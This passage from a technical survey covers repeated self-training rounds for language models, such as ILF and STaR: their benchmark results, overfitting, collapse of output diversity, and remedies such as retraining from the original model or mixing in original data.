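Scheurer and colleagues tried repeated rounds on a small scale, with 100 refinements per round. In the second round, they collected new critiques of summaries from a GPT-3 model trained on the first 100 refinements. In the third, they did the same with the model from the second round. Evaluators compared the resulting models' summaries with those from models trained on equally many refinements from the first round alone. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, and 50% means no difference.

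| Trained on refinements from several rounds | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, one after the other | Two batches from round 1, one after the other | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, one after the other | 200 from round 1, all at once | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, one after the other | 300 from round 1, all at once | 50.9% |
| Two rounds pooled, from the original GPT-3 | 200 from round 1, all at once | 48.9% |
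| Three rounds pooled, from the original GPT-3 | 300 from round 1, all at once | 55.6% |

Only the last result is clearly above 50%. Against the more realistic baselines, retraining the original model on all three rounds together helped, but continuing to train the same model did not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that continued training made the model forget what it had learned earlier. They can't explain why combining the rounds helped with three but not with two, and they note that the training settings may also have affected the results.

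The second round's drafts may be another reason for the weak results. FeedME generated the first round's drafts, but a GPT-3 model trained on 100 refinements generated the second round's. In the main experiments, such a model did slightly worse than FeedME, so the second round's drafts were probably no better than the first's. A fairer test of the loop would use enough data in the first round to produce a clear improvement.

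### Overfitting and lost diversity

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but accuracy on new problems did not. Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse at programming. Singh and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, since the programming set had only 2,342 problems, about a third as many as the mathematics set.

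The same prompts also tend to supply the most examples from round to round. Koh and colleagues followed individual questions through STaR's rounds. Of the quarter of questions the model had trained on most, 91% were still in the top quarter three rounds later, and 72% of the least-used quarter were still in the bottom quarter. More rounds therefore didn't correct the imbalance.

Overfitting doesn't always come with a loss of variety. Singh and colleagues kept up to ten solutions per problem for fine-tuning, and their largest fine-tuned model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested, although the lead was usually greatest with one attempt. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), where models learn to shorten formal proofs, reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but expert iteration did better when the best of 32 attempts was taken. So imitating selected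 answers can preserve more variety than reinforcement learning does.

However, even one round of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity in the version of a model trained to reason at length and 38% in the version trained to follow instructions. The paper links the larger loss to training answers that came from only two teacher models. ILF's refinements usually come from one. The remaining answers still varied in wording but had become more alike in meaning, so a check for repeated phrases could miss the loss.

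Research on models trained repeatedly on their own text finds the same direction of change over several rounds. *No Model Required* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that rare outputs disappear first, variety in sentence structure declines faster than variety in vocabulary or meaning, and creative tasks suffer most.

The choice of filter affects this decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. They measured compositionality, the degree to which a language builds complex meanings systematically from parts. Without a filter, compositionality rose, then fell. Filtering by success at a task sustained it, but discarding text at random did not. The benefit therefore came from the information in the filter, not from having less data.

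### What slows the decline

Retraining from the original model in every round keeps weight changes from accumulating. This fits the pooled ILF result and Singh and colleagues' finding that their models transferred better to a different programming test. But it can't restore answers that are missing from the data. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on filtered text from the previous generation, and vocabulary still became less varied. Those runs also reused the same random sampling noise in every generation, which the paper links to the loss of variety, so ordinary loops may lose variety more slowly.

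Mixing in original data restores missing answers but limits the average reward. Suppose that, in the four-answer example, half of each round's training data comes from the original policy and half from the current policy after tilting at τ = 1. The loop settles at probabilities of 0.28, 0.21, 0.38 and 0.13 for A, B, C and D. D remains, but the average reward levels off at 1.23 because the original data keep reintroducing A. Keeping accepted answers from earlier rounds would preserve D without bringing back A.

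Ferbach and colleagues saw a better trade-off with images. They rewarded a model for pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. Over ten rounds of training on selected images alone, some kinds of object became much more common than others, although the reward did not explicitly favor them. When two-thirds of the data came from the original set, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose. Their formal limit on how far the model can drift requires a larger share of original data. When each output is chosen from five candidates, the limit applies only if selected outputs make up less than a fifth of the data.

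Original data protect the loop less well against a bad judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect the loop when an attacker had manipulated the choices. The judge can also change over time. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' preferences shift with the model's output, which changes where the loop settles. Human critics who read one model's drafts for many rounds could similarly come to accept its habits.

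Fresh critiques can address both new errors and missing answers, but they have to be about the current policy's drafts, because a critique of an old draft may describe a fault the policy no longer has. Fresh critiques also take more resources than any other remedy, and each useful correction takes more as faults become harder to find.

Storing several good refinements per prompt takes much less work, since ILF already generates 5 or 30 and discards all but one. If D makes up 7% of the good refinements, it will be missing 93% of the time with one stored refinement, 70% with five, and 23% with 20. Refinements of the same draft and critique tend to be alike, so drawing them from different drafts would preserve more variety.

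The settings can also change between rounds. *B-STaR* (2024) chooses a new sampling temperature and filter threshold each time, using a small set of training questions (600 in its mathematics experiments) to balance variety against quality. ILF could similarly raise the token temperature when a prompt's refinements start to look the same, and tighten the judge's threshold when too many bad ones get through.
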